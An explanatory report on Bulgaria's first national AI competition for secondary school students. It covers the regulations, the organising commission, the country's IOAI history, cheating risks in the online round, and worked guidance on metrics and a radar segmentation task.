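# Bulgaria's first national artificial intelligence competition for school students

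## What the competition is and why Bulgaria started it

Bulgaria's National Artificial Intelligence Competition (hereafter the National Competition) is a contest for school students in grades 8 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 19. The Ministry of Education and Science and its regional office in Plovdiv first held it in the 2025–2026 school year. Up to 120 students could advance from an online round to a final in Plovdiv, which the ministry scheduled for 28 February to 1 March 2026. The top 16 students in the final would form an extended national team, and eight of them were to represent Bulgaria at the International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI). Five Bulgarians founded the IOAI, a yearly contest for secondary school students that was first held in Burgas, Bulgaria, in 2024.

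The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Регламент за организирането и провеждането на Националното състезание по изкуствен интелект* sets out the competition's rules for that school year. It lists four aims: to let students show their abilities in artificial intelligence, to give them a chance to apply research and practical methods to complex problems, to encourage students and their teachers to pursue deep knowledge and high results, and to motivate work with current technology. The regulations also include a chapter on choosing a team for the IOAI, but they don't list this as an aim.

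### Models, training and held-out data

The final mostly covers machine learning, which means making programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by hand. Such a program is built around a model, which is a formula with adjustable numbers. Training means changing those numbers until the formula gives good answers on the examples.

Suppose a student has 1,000 film reviews, each labelled favourable or unfavourable, and wants a program that can tell the two kinds apart. A very simple model gives every word a number, adds up the numbers for the words in a review, and classifies the review as favourable if the sum is above zero. Partway through training, "moving" might have the number +3, "dull" −2 and "but" 0, so the review "dull but moving" adds up to +1 and is classified as favourable. If its label is unfavourable, the training program subtracts 1 from each of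 the three words, which brings the sum to −2 and corrects the classification. After many passes through the examples, the numbers become useful without anyone having to write rules about particular words.

A high score on the reviews used for training is weak evidence that the model has learned anything general, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can memorise them. The student therefore trains the model on 800 reviews and keeps back the other 200, called held-out data. If the model gets 790 of the 800 right but only 120 of the 200, it has mostly memorised the training reviews. If it gets 170 of the 200 right, it will probably do about as well on new reviews of the same kind. A contest jury can also use held-out data to mark entries, since contestants cannot memorise answers they have never seen.

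### Olympiads and national competitions

Bulgarian schools have two kinds of official contest, student olympiads and national competitions. The same ministry rules govern both. The education minister approved the rules in October 2019, and the ministry has since amended them five times, most recently in December 2023.

The biology olympiad, which dates from 1975, is typical of the older kind. About 10,000 students take part, according to *National Biology Olympiad*, a profile on the International Biology Olympiad's website. They start with a round in their own school, the better ones go on to a regional round, and the top 120 reach the national round. Ten of those then sit a selection test for the four places on the international team. The National Competition also admits at most 120 finalists and has a selection stage after the final, but it uses one online test in place of the school and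 regional rounds.

Students could already present their computing work in an official competition, the information technology olympiad. Under the rules of the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science (2026), they enter projects they have built beforehand and take a test in the final. A project could well involve artificial intelligence, but it would be hard to rank a chatbot against a timetable program as finely as two answers to the same question. The National Competition gives all its finalists the same tasks.

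Official status brings the competition ministry funding and supervision, as well as recognition for students that a private contest could not offer. In the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Заповед № РД09-3885* (2025), the minister appointed the organisers, gave them a mandate and named the Plovdiv regional office as host of the final. The organisers' pay and travel costs come out of the ministry's 2026 budget for national olympiads and competitions, and a deputy minister, Emilia Lazarova, supervises the work. The regulations rule out any entry fee and provide for ministry certificates, an official grade and, for students with the top grade, the title of laureate. Students in their last year can present some of these documents to universities, which decide for themselves what weight to give them.

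### The Olympiad's beginnings in Burgas

Bulgarians had started international school contests before. The International Olympiad in Informatics, the main programming contest for secondary schools, began in Pravets in 1989 on Bulgaria's initiative, according to *Bulgarian Students Win Gold and Bronze at Informatics Olympiad in Japan* by BTA, the national news agency. At a press conference shortly before the Burgas event, the caretaker education minister, Galin Tsokov, said Bulgarians had also created the linguistics olympiad and a European junior olympiad in informatics.

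The idea for an artificial intelligence olympiad came up during the 2023 linguistics olympiad in the mountain resort of Bansko. Aleksandar Velinov, who has led Bulgaria's linguistics team almost continuously since 2003, told the education newspaper Az-buki that the founders wanted a more up-to-date contest than one limited to fundamental science, and one closer to what pupils will do at university. They first considered computational linguistics, the study of how computers can process human language, and then widened the plan to include all of artificial intelligence.

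Velinov's co-founders were Lora Dineva, who had spent more than ten years organising linguistics events; Rositsa Dekova, a linguist at Plovdiv University; Iva Gumnishka, a former linguistics olympiad gold medallist whose company prepares data for AI; and Elena Marinova, co-founder of the software firm Musala Soft. Their foundation, LERAI, is named after the first initials of the five founders. The Bulgarian president was the event's patron, the education ministry and the city of Burgas gave institutional support, and Google was the main sponsor.

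The organisers said before the event that a new olympiad usually draws 10 to 15 teams. For this one, 44 signed up, and the organisers had to find a larger venue. In the end, 41 teams of up to four competed between 9 and 15 August 2024, with nearly 200 students from six continents.

In the scientific round, as the IOAI's *2024 Bulgaria* describes it, teams trained new models. They had a month at home for three tasks and then eight hours in Burgas for three more. Each set had one task in machine learning, one in computer vision (getting programs to interpret images) and one in natural language processing (the same for text). In the second round, the practical one, teams had four hours to make images and a video for a remix of "Love", a song by the Bulgarian pop singer Maria Ilieva, using existing AI tools. The jury chose the best entries, and the other contestants then judged those.

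Bulgaria entered two teams and won three awards, but the Bulgarian media disagree about which round they came from. BNR's *Three medals for the Bulgarian teams at the first International Olympiad* (2024), a report by the national radio, lists a gold and a bronze in the practical round and a bronze in the theoretical one. The organisers' list, in the IOAI's *The World’s Best Students in AI Honoured* (2024), puts both Bulgarian teams among the bronze medallists of the scientific round and one of them among the four gold medallists of the practical round. It also names all ten bronze awards of the practical round, and none is Bulgarian. The news agency's report, BTA's *Bulgaria Wins One Gold, Two Bronze Medals in 1st International AI Olympiad*, and the account Az-buki printed after the event both agree with the organisers, so the radio's version is almost certainly a mistake.

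This difference matters because the National Competition, which came later, resembles the scientific round and has nothing like the music video. The gold shows that four Bulgarian students could use ready-made tools inventively, but the two bronzes are the relevant results for training models. Of the 41 teams in the scientific round, four won gold, seven silver and ten bronze, so the Bulgarian teams finished between 12th and 21st.

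### How Bulgaria chose its teams before, and Beijing

Bulgaria had no national artificial intelligence contest when it founded the Olympiad. According to the IOAI's list of participants, *Countries & territories*, the education ministry is the responsible body for Bulgaria, and the team is drawn from the top students in the selections for the international olympiads in mathematics, informatics and linguistics. The list is undated, and Bulgaria's entry still read that way in April 2026, after the National Competition's final. The entry is the best available description of how the team was chosen in both 2024 and 2025, but it may have been only a summary.

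The 2024 teams only partly fit the entry's description. As it suggests, one member had a silver medal from the informatics olympiad and another had competed for Bulgaria in linguistics. Others came from research. Two had competed in Regeneron ISEF, a large international science fair for secondary schools, and a third had been doing research in artificial intelligence for a little over a year. Two members, including the informatics medallist, had also won top prizes in the ministry's competition for young talents. Yoan Salambashev, the teams' main leader, told Az-buki that they included "some of our best young researchers and linguists" and had been training since June, about two months before the event. It is unclear how the ministry weighed a research project against a place in a mathematics selection, and students outside those circles had no obvious way to join.

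Some other countries were already choosing their students differently. Brazil had run its own three-phase AI olympiad since 2021 and sent its best performers to Burgas. The olympiad's founder also went, partly to help other countries set up similar contests. The United Arab Emirates had picked the pupils with the highest IQ scores in its schools.

The second IOAI took place in Beijing in August 2025 and was much larger, with 77 teams from 61 countries and regions according to the IOAI's *2025 Press release #3* (2025). Students now competed for medals individually, with a separate team challenge, so the results cannot be compared directly with those from Burgas.

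Bulgaria sent eight students, and three of them won bronze. These figures come from an unofficial tally of medals by country, but the tally agrees with other sources where one can check it. Its two golds and five silvers for Singapore, and its count of 284 contestants, match what the Singapore Ministry of Education (2025) reported. Its three silvers and three bronzes for the United States match the IOAI's *USA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Team Members Earned 3 Silver Medals* (2025).

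In Beijing, 142 of the 284 contestants won medals. At that rate, a delegation of eight would expect four. Bulgaria won three, all bronze, while all eight of neighbouring Romania's students won medals, five of them gold or silver. Bulgaria's result was modest for a founding country. Neither the regulations nor the minister's order lists it as a reason for starting the National Competition, though it may have been one.

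The old selection method is not obviously to blame either. According to the IOAI's list, Malaysia chooses its team as Bulgaria did, from the national rounds for the mathematics, informatics and linguistics olympiads, and all four of its students won medals in Beijing. Strong mathematicians and programmers can evidently learn to train models in time. The better argument for a dedicated contest is access, because it tests the same skill as the IOAI and is open to students who have never stood out in the other three subjects.

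### The National Commission

On 29 December 2025, the minister, Krasimir Valchev, appointed the people who would run the National Competition. His order required them to follow an annex to an earlier order, dated 26 August 2025, so the ministry was probably planning the contest by late summer. But the appointment left the National Commission only six weeks to hold and mark the online round, because the regulations required the list of finalists by 10 February 2026.

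The commission has seven members. Salambashev, the chair, works at UNITe, a research centre at Sofia University. He competed in linguistics as a pupil at the mathematics school in Plovdiv, and later studied computer science at Sofia University and did research on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. In Burgas he led the team that won the gold and one of the bronzes. Melania Berbatova, Maria Nisheva-Pavlova and Trifon Trifonov are also academics at Sofia University. The other three members come from companies: Kiril Dimitrov from Green Street Bulgaria, Alexis Datseris from Ontotext, which had been a sponsor of the Burgas Olympiad, and Miroslav Uzunov from Tendex. The regulations also allowed schoolteachers and researchers from the Bulgarian Academy of Sciences, but judging by the affiliations in the order, the commission has neither.

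Its duties run from the first draft of the rules to the last report. Under the regulations, the commission:

- writes the regulations themselves, and the tasks and marking criteria for both rounds;
- runs and marks the online round and decides who reaches the final;
- picks the jury for the final, lays down how to keep the entries anonymous, and draws up the ranking;
- trains the extended national team, holds its selection tests, and proposes the national team to the minister at least 15 working days before the IOAI;
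- reports to the ministry on the students' results within 10 working days after the IOAI.

That is a great deal of influence for seven people, and in a country with few specialists in the field, some of them are likely to know some of the contestants. As safeguards, the regulations bar members from charging students for competition coaching and require each member to sign a declaration that nothing in their circumstances would compromise objective marking or the secrecy of the tasks. The coaching ban does not cover free lessons or lessons that a school or sponsor pays for. A wider ban would have been awkward, because the commission's job includes preparing the best 16 students for the IOAI.

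## Entering the competition and sitting its two rounds

Students in grades 8 to 12 at any state, municipal, private or foreign school in Bulgaria could enter the National Competition. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science opened it to daytime students and those on individual or self-study programmes, but not to evening or distance learners, or to Bulgarians at schools abroad. The regulations did not require Bulgarian citizenship, a teacher's recommendation or a result in an earlier contest, so a student whose school had never taught machine learning could enter on the same terms as one from a specialised mathematics school.

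Entry was free. The only document the regulations require is a consent form, which goes to the head of the student's school beforehand. Students aged 16 or over sign it themselves, and a parent or guardian signs for younger ones. The form covers separate permissions for publishing the student's results with their full name, school, grade and town, and for using photographs or video of the student to publicise the event.

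Students can still compete if either permission is refused. Unless the student or parent has expressly agreed to publication, the results appear under a code number that the school gives the student. Students can also ask to stay out of the photographs.

### The online round

Under the regulations, the first round is a two-hour test on Edu Space, an online testing platform. It has multiple-choice and open-ended questions covering both theory and practical skills. All five grades take the same test, and up to 120 students with the best scores go on to the final. There is no minimum score to qualify, and no places are reserved for any grade or region.

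The regulations also have no rule for ties at the cut-off. If the students ranked 115th to 125th all had the same score, a strict reading of "up to 120" would let the National Commission admit only the 114 above them. The regulations do cover ties for the extended national team, which includes everyone tied for 16th place. A tie is more likely in the online round, because many students can get the same score on a short test.

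It is unclear when the round took place. The regulations leave the date to the minister's calendar of national competitions, but the calendar in the Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science's *Заповед № РД09-2075/26.08.2025 г* (2025) does not list an artificial intelligence competition. The minister told the commission to follow this calendar, an annex from August, but because it omits the competition, that instruction is poor evidence that the ministry was already planning the contest in late summer. The ministry also cites an internal report of 3 December 2025 in the order appointing the commission, and may well have added the competition during the autumn.

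The round almost certainly fell between 29 December, when the minister appointed the commission, and 10 February, when the list of finalists was due on the ministry's website. Those were busy weeks for the students most likely to do well. The calendar lists a national linguistics competition in Sofia on 16–18 January and a winter mathematics competition in Yambol a week later, followed by the regional rounds of the linguistics and mathematics olympiads on 7 and 8 February. No national round in mathematics, informatics or linguistics fell on the weekend of the final.

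Published sources appear to give no count of the students who sat the online round, no exact attendance for the final and no account of how the day in Plovdiv went. The missing entry figure matters most, because the online round would have eliminated only the weakest of 150 entrants, but with 1,500 it would have been harder to get through than many finals. As a rough comparison, 1,434 students from 23 regions took part in the national financial literacy contest in 2026, according to BTA's *7th National Financial Literacy Competition Sets Records*. If the artificial intelligence contest had drawn as many, about one entrant in twelve would have reached Plovdiv, but it probably drew fewer because it was new and few schools teach the subject.

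### One test in place of two local rounds

Most of the ministry's olympiads have two local rounds before the national one. In informatics, for example, the municipal round had to take place by 11 January 2026, the regional round was on 14 February and the national round began on 13 March. The AI competition's two-round format has precedents among the national competitions, including one in practical finance, and several others consist of a single event.

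The commission had six weeks, so it seems to have had little choice but to hold the first round online. Local rounds would have needed people in every region who could supervise the test and mark open questions about neural networks, and most regions probably have few teachers who could do the marking. An online test also spares students a journey, which helps those who live far from the big cities.

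The drawback is that a place in the final depends on a single two-hour online test. In a three-round olympiad, students have usually shown their ability twice before they reach the national round, so a lucky guess or a bit of help in the first round matters less. Here, a student who guessed well on the closed questions could take the place of a better one, and under the regulations, a student whose connection failed had no second chance. A test this short also leaves little time for training and improving a model, which is most of what finalists do in Plovdiv. Someone who is good at recalling definitions may do well online and badly in the final, and someone who would do well in the final may just as easily do badly online.

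### Chatbots and the online round

The regulations don't specify whether students take the online test at home or at school, and they mention no invigilator, camera or other supervision. The ban on outside devices and the rule on removing students who cheat are both in the section on the final. A student taking the test at home could not tell from the regulations alone whether looking something up was cheating. The commission may have given entrants separate instructions, and the ministry's general rules for competitions may also apply.

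Chatbots can answer ordinary questions about machine learning and write short programs. Nearly 95% of Bulgarian students use artificial intelligence for their studies, according to the front page of Az-buki's *Близо 95% от учениците използват изкуствен интелект за учебни цели* (2026). This suggests that almost any contestant tempted to cheat would have had the means, and that students interested in the subject would have known which tools to use. The figure covers studying, though, and doesn't show how many contestants cheated with a chatbot.

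The harm cheating could do depends on the number of entrants. Suppose 600 students take the test, and 60 of them use a chatbot to outscore everyone else. They fill half of the 120 places. If they are otherwise typical entrants, 12 of them would have qualified anyway, so the other 48 have each displaced an honest student. The best 60 honest students still reach the final, and only the top 16 finalists join the extended national team. Cheating at this level would therefore be unfair to students near the cut-off but would probably do little damage to the selection of the team.

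With more cheating, honest entrants with higher scores would lose their places too. Once 120 students cheat successfully, no place is left for an honest entrant who scores below them. That would take one in five of 600 entrants, but only one in twelve if as many students entered as in the financial literacy contest.

Cheating in the online round gives a student only a limited advantage, because scores from that round don't count towards the final ranking and finalists work for six hours without a chatbot. A student who qualified with a chatbot's help would probably finish near the bottom, but would still have taken another student's place at the final in Plovdiv.

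Other countries' contests deal with chatbot use in different ways. In the Ukrainian Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (*UOAI 2026*), the first of three stages consists of multiple-choice questions that students can work on for two weeks, using any resources they like, including chatbots. Honest students therefore aren't disadvantaged by obeying a rule that others ignore. But the scores reveal little about who knows the subject, so selection has to rely mainly on the two later stages. Bulgaria's competition had only one later stage, with a fixed number of seats.

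Another Ukrainian contest, run by A+, goes further in the same direction. Its online round of multiple-choice questions ran from 17 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and students could join at any time, according to A+'s *National AI Olympiad*. Questions can't stay secret in a round that is open for more than six weeks, but A+ presents the round as an introduction to the topic and a check of basic digital and media literacy. Secrecy hardly matters for that purpose, though it would matter a great deal if the round had to pick the best 120.

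The Italian olympiad changes the type of question instead. H-FARM's *Artificial Intelligence Olympiad*, an announcement by a school with two students in the Italian final, describes the selection phase as one practical task in which students process a dataset, produce correct outputs and train a model if that helps. This is much closer than a quiz to what finalists do in Plovdiv, so it should better predict who will do well there. It offers little protection against cheating, since today's AI systems can also do much of this work.

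The simplest protection would have been to keep the online test but have students take it at school, at a fixed hour, with a teacher in the room. The teacher would not need to understand artificial intelligence, because the platform would deliver the questions and the commission would mark the answers. The ministry already runs its regional olympiad rounds at fixed times, and every entrant's consent form already goes through a school. Some small schools might have struggled to find enough computers, and students on self-study programmes would have had to travel, but a fairer list of finalists seems worth these modest difficulties.

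Watching students at home would be harder. A webcam pointed at a 14-year-old's bedroom for two hours is intrusive and can miss a phone beside the keyboard. Software that locks the browser would also miss the phone. Shuffling the questions makes it harder for friends to share answers but doesn't stop them from using chatbots. A short video call after the test would be more useful, because a student who had worked out the answer to an open question could usually explain it. Ten-minute calls with the top 150 students would take 25 hours, or less than four hours for each of the commission's seven members.

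### The final in Plovdiv

The regulations gave finalists at least 18 days between the publication of the list and the weekend in Plovdiv. They let the head of the city's Academician Kiril Popov mathematics school choose the venue, but did not specify who would pay for finalists' travel and accommodation. A student from Vidin, in the far north-west, could face a much larger bill than one from Plovdiv, unless a school, a sponsor or the ministry covered it.

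Finalists have six hours, including the time their models take to train, to complete three practical tasks. They work on computers that the host provides, with the operating system and software already installed. They may not bring any electronic devices, including calculators and smartwatches.

Identical computers matter more here than in most school contests. Training a large model can take many times longer on an ordinary laptop than on a machine with a powerful graphics processor, a chip that does many calculations at once. A student with a faster machine can therefore try more versions of a model in the same time. Using the host's computers removes that advantage if they are all alike. The regulations don't specify how powerful they must be, so the commission had to set tasks that the available computers could handle.

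The main programming language is Python, which most machine learning researchers use. It has free libraries of ready-made code. The regulations list examples such as NumPy for calculations on large arrays, Pandas for tables of data, Scikit-learn for older machine learning methods, and PyTorch and TensorFlow for neural networks, the layered models behind most current AI. With these, a student can train a simple model in a few lines of code. The hard part is choosing the method, preparing the data and working out why the first attempt did badly.

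In the final, students can visit only websites that the commission has chosen in advance, which carry the official documentation of programming languages and libraries. Students can look up what a command does and how to use it, so those who understand a method don't lose time because they have forgotten the name of a setting. Access is limited to these sites because the final would otherwise partly test how well students use chatbots.

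The compromise is sensible but has drawbacks. Machine learning professionals search forums, download pretrained models and increasingly work with AI assistants. Finalists can do none of this, unless the commission supplies a trained model with the task. The rule also favours students who already know the libraries, because documentation is far more useful to someone who knows what to look for, and most of it is in English. Some documentation sites now have their own chatbots, so the commission would have needed to check each site on its list.

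The head of the host institution, the commission and an expert from the ministry or its regional office are responsible for supervising the final. If a finalist uses a forbidden device, copies, or passes answers to someone else, the organisers remove them from the contest. The invigilators and the head of the host school, or a member of the commission, sign a record of the incident, and the jury does not mark the student's work.

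The other finalists' work goes to the jury without names. The host replaces the names electronically, as the commission instructs, and restores them afterwards. This applies to everyone and is separate from the code numbers for students who don't want their names published. Anonymity is particularly important here because the commission's chair is a former pupil of the mathematics school in Plovdiv, and some of its present pupils may well have been in the final. However, the host handles the names and might have pupils competing too. It would have been safer to give that job to someone from another city.

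### One group for five grades

Students in grades 8 to 12 compete in a single group in both rounds. A 14-year-old competes with 18-year-olds who have had four more years of mathematics, including much of what helps in understanding how a model learns. The informatics olympiad has five groups, with grades 7 and 8 together and separate groups for grades 9–10 and 11–12. The linguistics olympiad has a group for each grade from 8 to 12 in its national round. The mathematics olympiad is more similar to the new contest, with grades 9 to 12 together in its national round, but eighth-graders still have their own group.

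Artificial intelligence contests in Romania and Russia also make more allowance for age. Romania's national olympiad, held on 17–20 April 2026 for the top students from the county stage, ranked each grade separately, according to HRIA (2026), a Romanian AI project that helped organise it. Russia's invitational stage in artificial intelligence has junior, middle and senior levels. Juniors get 90 minutes and the other two levels get 120, according to the Talent and Success Foundation's *ICT* (2026).

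A single group for all grades makes sense for choosing a national team. The Olympiad doesn't give younger students easier tasks, so Bulgaria needs to know who its best eight are, whatever their age. Separate tasks for each grade would also have been too much work for the seven-person commission in its first year. It would have had to write up to five sets for each round and then find a way to compare a high score on an easy set with a middling score on a hard one.

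Making no allowance for age in the online round makes less sense for encouraging students to take up the subject. The regulations provide certificates for the top three in each grade, but only finalists can earn them. If three eighth-graders reached the final in Plovdiv, all three would get a certificate, while a fourth who narrowly missed the cut-off would get nothing. The commission could have reserved ten places in the final for each grade and given the other 70 to the best remaining students. Students in every grade would then have competed with each other for places, and the effect on the national team would have been very small because anyone in the overall top 70 would still have qualified.

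## What the tasks ask of a contestant

In most practical machine learning tasks, students get one set of examples with the right answers and another without them, and write a program to fill in the missing answers. The final in Plovdiv has three practical tasks, presumably of this kind. The Bulgarian Ministry of Education and Science lists five areas for them: classical machine learning, neural networks and deep learning, data processing, computer vision, and natural language processing. The list is open-ended, so the National Commission could also have set a task in another area, such as recorded speech.

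The ministry doesn't appear to have published the tasks from either round. The regulations require the commission's chair or the host school to keep the finalists' work until the end of the school year, but do not require anyone to release the questions. Students preparing for a second competition therefore have no past papers, the usual training material for an olympiad. The closest substitute is IOAI's online archive, which has all six individual tasks from Beijing with their data and reference solutions.

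### The five areas

Classical machine learning means the methods that came before today's large neural networks, and it mostly deals with tables. A student must pick a method that suits the table, train it and check it on held-out data. Classical methods include the film-review model described earlier, decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, and clustering, which sorts similar cases into groups without labels. In one task from Kazakhstan's team selection, students clustered football players by their statistics, according to *awesome ioai tasks*, a public collection of problems from the Olympiad and national selections.

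For neural networks and deep learning, a student must be able to build a network, train it and work out why training has gone wrong. A network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each layer calculates weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple operation to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. Without that second operation, a hundred layers could do no more than one, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is another weighted sum. During training, the library calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then moves every weight slightly in the better direction, by steps whose size the student chooses. If the steps are too large, the error jumps around, and if they are too small, training won't finish within the six hours.

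Data processing turns raw data into a form a model can learn from. The student has to fill or remove gaps, turn categories into numbers and put the columns on comparable scales. For example, if a program searches a table of ages and salaries for people similar to a given person, a difference of 1,000 euros counts fifty times as much as a difference of 20 years, so age has almost no effect on the result until someone rescales the columns. One of the Olympiad's 2024 tasks tested almost only data processing. The organisers fixed the model, and students could improve their results only by preparing better inputs.

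In computer vision, a student must be able to write a program that classifies a whole image, finds the objects in it or labels each of its pixels. A program receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a list of 150,528 numbers. Most vision networks process these numbers with filters, small grids of weights that slide across the image and respond to a pattern, such as an edge, wherever it occurs. The network learns the weights in training. A filter needs few weights because it uses the same ones across the whole image.

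Natural language processing requires a student to turn text into numbers and then train a model on them, or adapt a language model that someone else has trained. In Bulgarian, the definite article is an ending, so a program that only counts words treats "книга" (book) and "книгата" (the book) as unrelated. Modern language models mostly avoid this problem by splitting words into pieces. The regulations don't specify whether the data in the final would be in Bulgarian or English.

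The five areas overlap, so three tasks can easily cover them all. Labelling photographs with a neural network, for example, involves three of the areas. If the commission followed the Olympiad's example, vision would have been the most useful area to practise, because at least five of the six Beijing tasks used images or data that a program can treat as images.

The online round also tests theory. In an invented closed question, contestants might be told that a model scores 99% on its training data and 70% on held-out data, then choose which of four changes is most likely to help. In an open one, they might calculate how many numbers a 5 by 5 pixel filter produces as it slides over a 32 by 32 image. The filter fits in 28 positions across and 28 down, so the answer is 784. Other countries' first rounds vary a good deal. In the United Kingdom, students answer three long questions on programming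 and deep learning, while another qualifier in the collection has 25 multiple-choice questions and 10 blanks to fill in.

### Precision, recall and F1

A metric is the formula that turns a program's answers into a score. Finalists should read it before they write any code, because a program that does well on one metric can do badly on another. The simplest metric is accuracy, the share of correct answers. It is misleading when one answer is far more common than the others.

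Take an invented example. A factory has 1,000 photographs of its products, and 50 of them show a defect. A program that answers "no defect" every time is right about 950 photographs, so its accuracy is 95%, but it finds none of the defects. Another program flags 60 photographs as defective. It is right about 40 of them, and the other 20 are false alarms. Three measures describe its performance better than accuracy does:

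- Precision is the share of flagged photographs that really show a defect: 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67.
- Recall is the share of all the defects that the program found: 40 ÷ 50 = 0.80.
- F1 combines the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.73.

F1 uses this formula instead of an ordinary average because a program can get perfect recall by flagging everything. Its precision would then be 0.05, but the ordinary average would still be 0.53. The F1 score would be only 0.10, because a very low value on either measure pulls it down.

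Most models give a probability instead of a yes or no, and the student chooses the threshold above which the program flags a photograph. The table shows how the choice might affect the scores in the factory example.

| Program | Defects found | False alarms | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no defect" | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| High threshold | 30 | 5 | 97.5% | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
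| Medium threshold | 40 | 20 | 97.0% | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Low threshold | 45 | 60 | 93.5% | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Flags everything | 50 | 950 | 5.0% | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The high threshold gives the best accuracy, but the medium one gives the best F1. A student can try dozens of thresholds on held-out data in a few seconds without retraining the model, so changing the threshold is often the quickest way to improve a result.

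### A worked task: finding people with radar

Radar is a task from the 2025 Olympiad in Beijing, not from Plovdiv. *IOAI 2025 Day 1* (2025), part of an unofficial set of write-ups in an IOAI solution repository, summarises it. For each case, contestants get six images from a radar feed. Their program must label every pixel as background, wall or human.

A correct wall or human pixel earns 50 points, and a correct background pixel earns 1. The organisers divide the total by the highest possible total. *Radar human detection erasenet*, one developer's account of what seems to be the same task, gives the image size as 50 rows for distance and 181 columns for direction, or 9,050 pixels.

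The student first works out what the metric rewards. In an invented example, a case has 8,800 background pixels, 200 wall pixels and 50 human pixels. The maximum score is 8,800 + 250 × 50 = 21,300 points. Labelling everything as background scores 8,800, or 41%. Labelling everything as wall scores 10,000, or 47%, even though nearly every pixel is wrong.

One model correctly labels 120 of the 250 wall and human pixels and mislabels 50 background pixels. It labels about 98% of all pixels correctly but scores 69%. A second model correctly labels 210 of the 250 but mislabels 500 background pixels. Its accuracy is lower, at 94%, but its score is higher, at 88%, so a student who chose between them by accuracy would submit the lower-scoring model.

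By the same reasoning, the program should give each pixel the label with the highest expected score. On average, the label "background" earns points equal to the model's probability of background, while "human" and "wall" each earn 50 times their own probability. If the probabilities are 0.90 for background, 0.02 for wall and 0.08 for human, the labels are worth 0.9, 1 and 4 points respectively, so the program should answer "human" even though the pixel is very probably background. When a wall is ruled out, "human" is the better answer if its probability exceeds 1 in 51, or about 2%.

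Next, the student plots the six images beside the correct labels for a dozen cases, which takes a few minutes. Walls should stand out in the images that show static echoes, and walking people in those that show moving ones. The plots can also reveal broken files, images on very different scales, or labels that don't line up with the images. The student also counts the pixels of each kind, so that the real proportions can replace the invented ones in the calculation above.

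The first model should be simple enough to finish in half an hour. One option is a classical model that converts each pixel's six radar values into three probabilities. A thousand cases would contain about nine million pixels, far more than it needs. The student can keep all the wall and human pixels and a random one in fifty of the background pixels. This speeds up training and builds in the 50-to-1 scoring, because it cuts the background pixels to a fiftieth of their real number. The program can then just choose the most probable label.

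Before training anything, the student sets aside perhaps a fifth of the cases as held-out data. These should be whole cases, not scattered pixels, because neighbouring pixels in one image are nearly alike. If the radar recorded several cases in the same room, they should all go on the same side of the split. Otherwise, the student would be measuring how well the model recognises a room it was trained on. The student then calculates the first model's contest score on the held-out cases and submits its answers, mainly to check the file format.

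The simple model cannot reliably tell whether a bright pixel is part of a wall, part of a person or noise, because that requires looking at the pixels around it. The usual remedy is a U-Net, a neural network that labels every pixel of an image. It first shrinks the image in several stages, so that its later layers cover large areas and can recognise a long wall. It then enlarges the result to the original size. At each size, a shortcut carries fine detail from the shrinking half to the enlarging half, which lets the network draw sharp outlines.

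A U-Net with four shrinking stages halves the height and width four times, but neither dimension of the 50 by 181 image divides evenly by 16. The student can pad the image with zeros to 64 by 192 and crop the output back to the original size. In training, the program multiplies the penalty for mistakes on wall and human pixels by 50. If it also multiplied the final probabilities by 50, those pixels would count 2,500 times as much as background, and the model would predict people and walls almost everywhere.

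Contestants from many countries scored 82 points or more with a U-Net, according to the IOAI solution repository. To improve further, the student changes one thing at a time and checks the score on held-out data each time. Mirroring the images from left to right gives extra training cases, because a mirrored room is still plausible. Turning them upside down would be a bad idea because it swaps near and far, and distant objects return weaker echoes. Averaging the answers of two or three separately trained models usually helps a little.

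Finally, the student prepares the test cases in exactly the same way as the training cases, runs the best model on them, and checks that the output has 50 rows, 181 columns and only the three permitted labels. Restarting the program and running it from top to bottom also helps, because many students write code in a notebook, a document of short pieces of code that they can run in any order. A notebook can appear to work only because something from a deleted piece is still in memory.

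This task would probably have been feasible in Plovdiv, because each image has less than a fifth of the pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph and a small U-Net does not need a very powerful machine. The rules of IOAI (2025) guaranteed every contestant in Beijing a graphics processor with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, while the regulations for Plovdiv set no such minimum.

Contestants in Beijing had also been able to practise on related problems at home. For Chicken Counting, another of the tasks, the home problem was to forecast weather from satellite images, according to IOAI. The regulations for the National Competition do not provide for home tasks, so its finalists had to recognise the type of problem themselves.

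Chicken Counting shows another way the metric can guide a solution. Contestants had to count the chickens in photographs of a farm by producing a map that gave each pixel a fraction of a chicken. The organisers scored only how close the map's sum was to the true number. A map could therefore put every chicken in the wrong place and still get full marks, and a student short of time could have tried to predict the total directly. The training maps were still useful because they gave the model the chickens' locations as well as their number.

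The IOAI solution repository describes an Australian solution that earned 88 points. It replaced the supplied image model with ResNet50, a widely used network already trained on ordinary photographs, and left that network's weights unchanged. A U-Net then turned ResNet50's features into a map. Some maps contained a negative number of chickens, and the write-up recommends replacing negative values with zero in the last layer. A finalist in Plovdiv could have used the same method only if the organisers had put a trained copy of ResNet50 on the computers.

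### Dividing the six hours

The Olympiad also gives contestants six hours a day. IOAI (2026) set the same limit, with three problems a day, for a parallel contest in which AI models would attempt the students' tasks. An even split allows two hours per task, but working through the tasks in order is risky because a student who gets stuck on the second may never reach the third, which could be the easiest.

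A safer plan is to spend the first 20 minutes reading all three tasks and looking briefly at the data, then 40 minutes per task building a simple model and producing a valid answer. After 2 hours and 20 minutes, the student has something to hand in for every task. The student spends the next 2 hours and 45 minutes improving the answers, about 55 minutes per task, and keeps the last 55 minutes in reserve for failed training runs and final checks.

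This order makes sense because the three tasks carry equal marks and the first model usually brings the largest gain. Suppose the first hour on a task produces a model that earns 50 points, the second hour adds 20 and the third adds 5. A third hour on one task then earns far fewer points than a first hour on another. The plan should still adapt to the tasks. If one needs only a small change to a familiar program, the student can finish it early and spend the time saved on another.

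Training time complicates the timetable, but while a network trains for one task, students can clean data or write code for another. Starting two large training runs at once is less useful, because they share a processor and slow each other down. The program should save a copy of the model after each pass through the data, so that students can stop training early and still have a model to submit.

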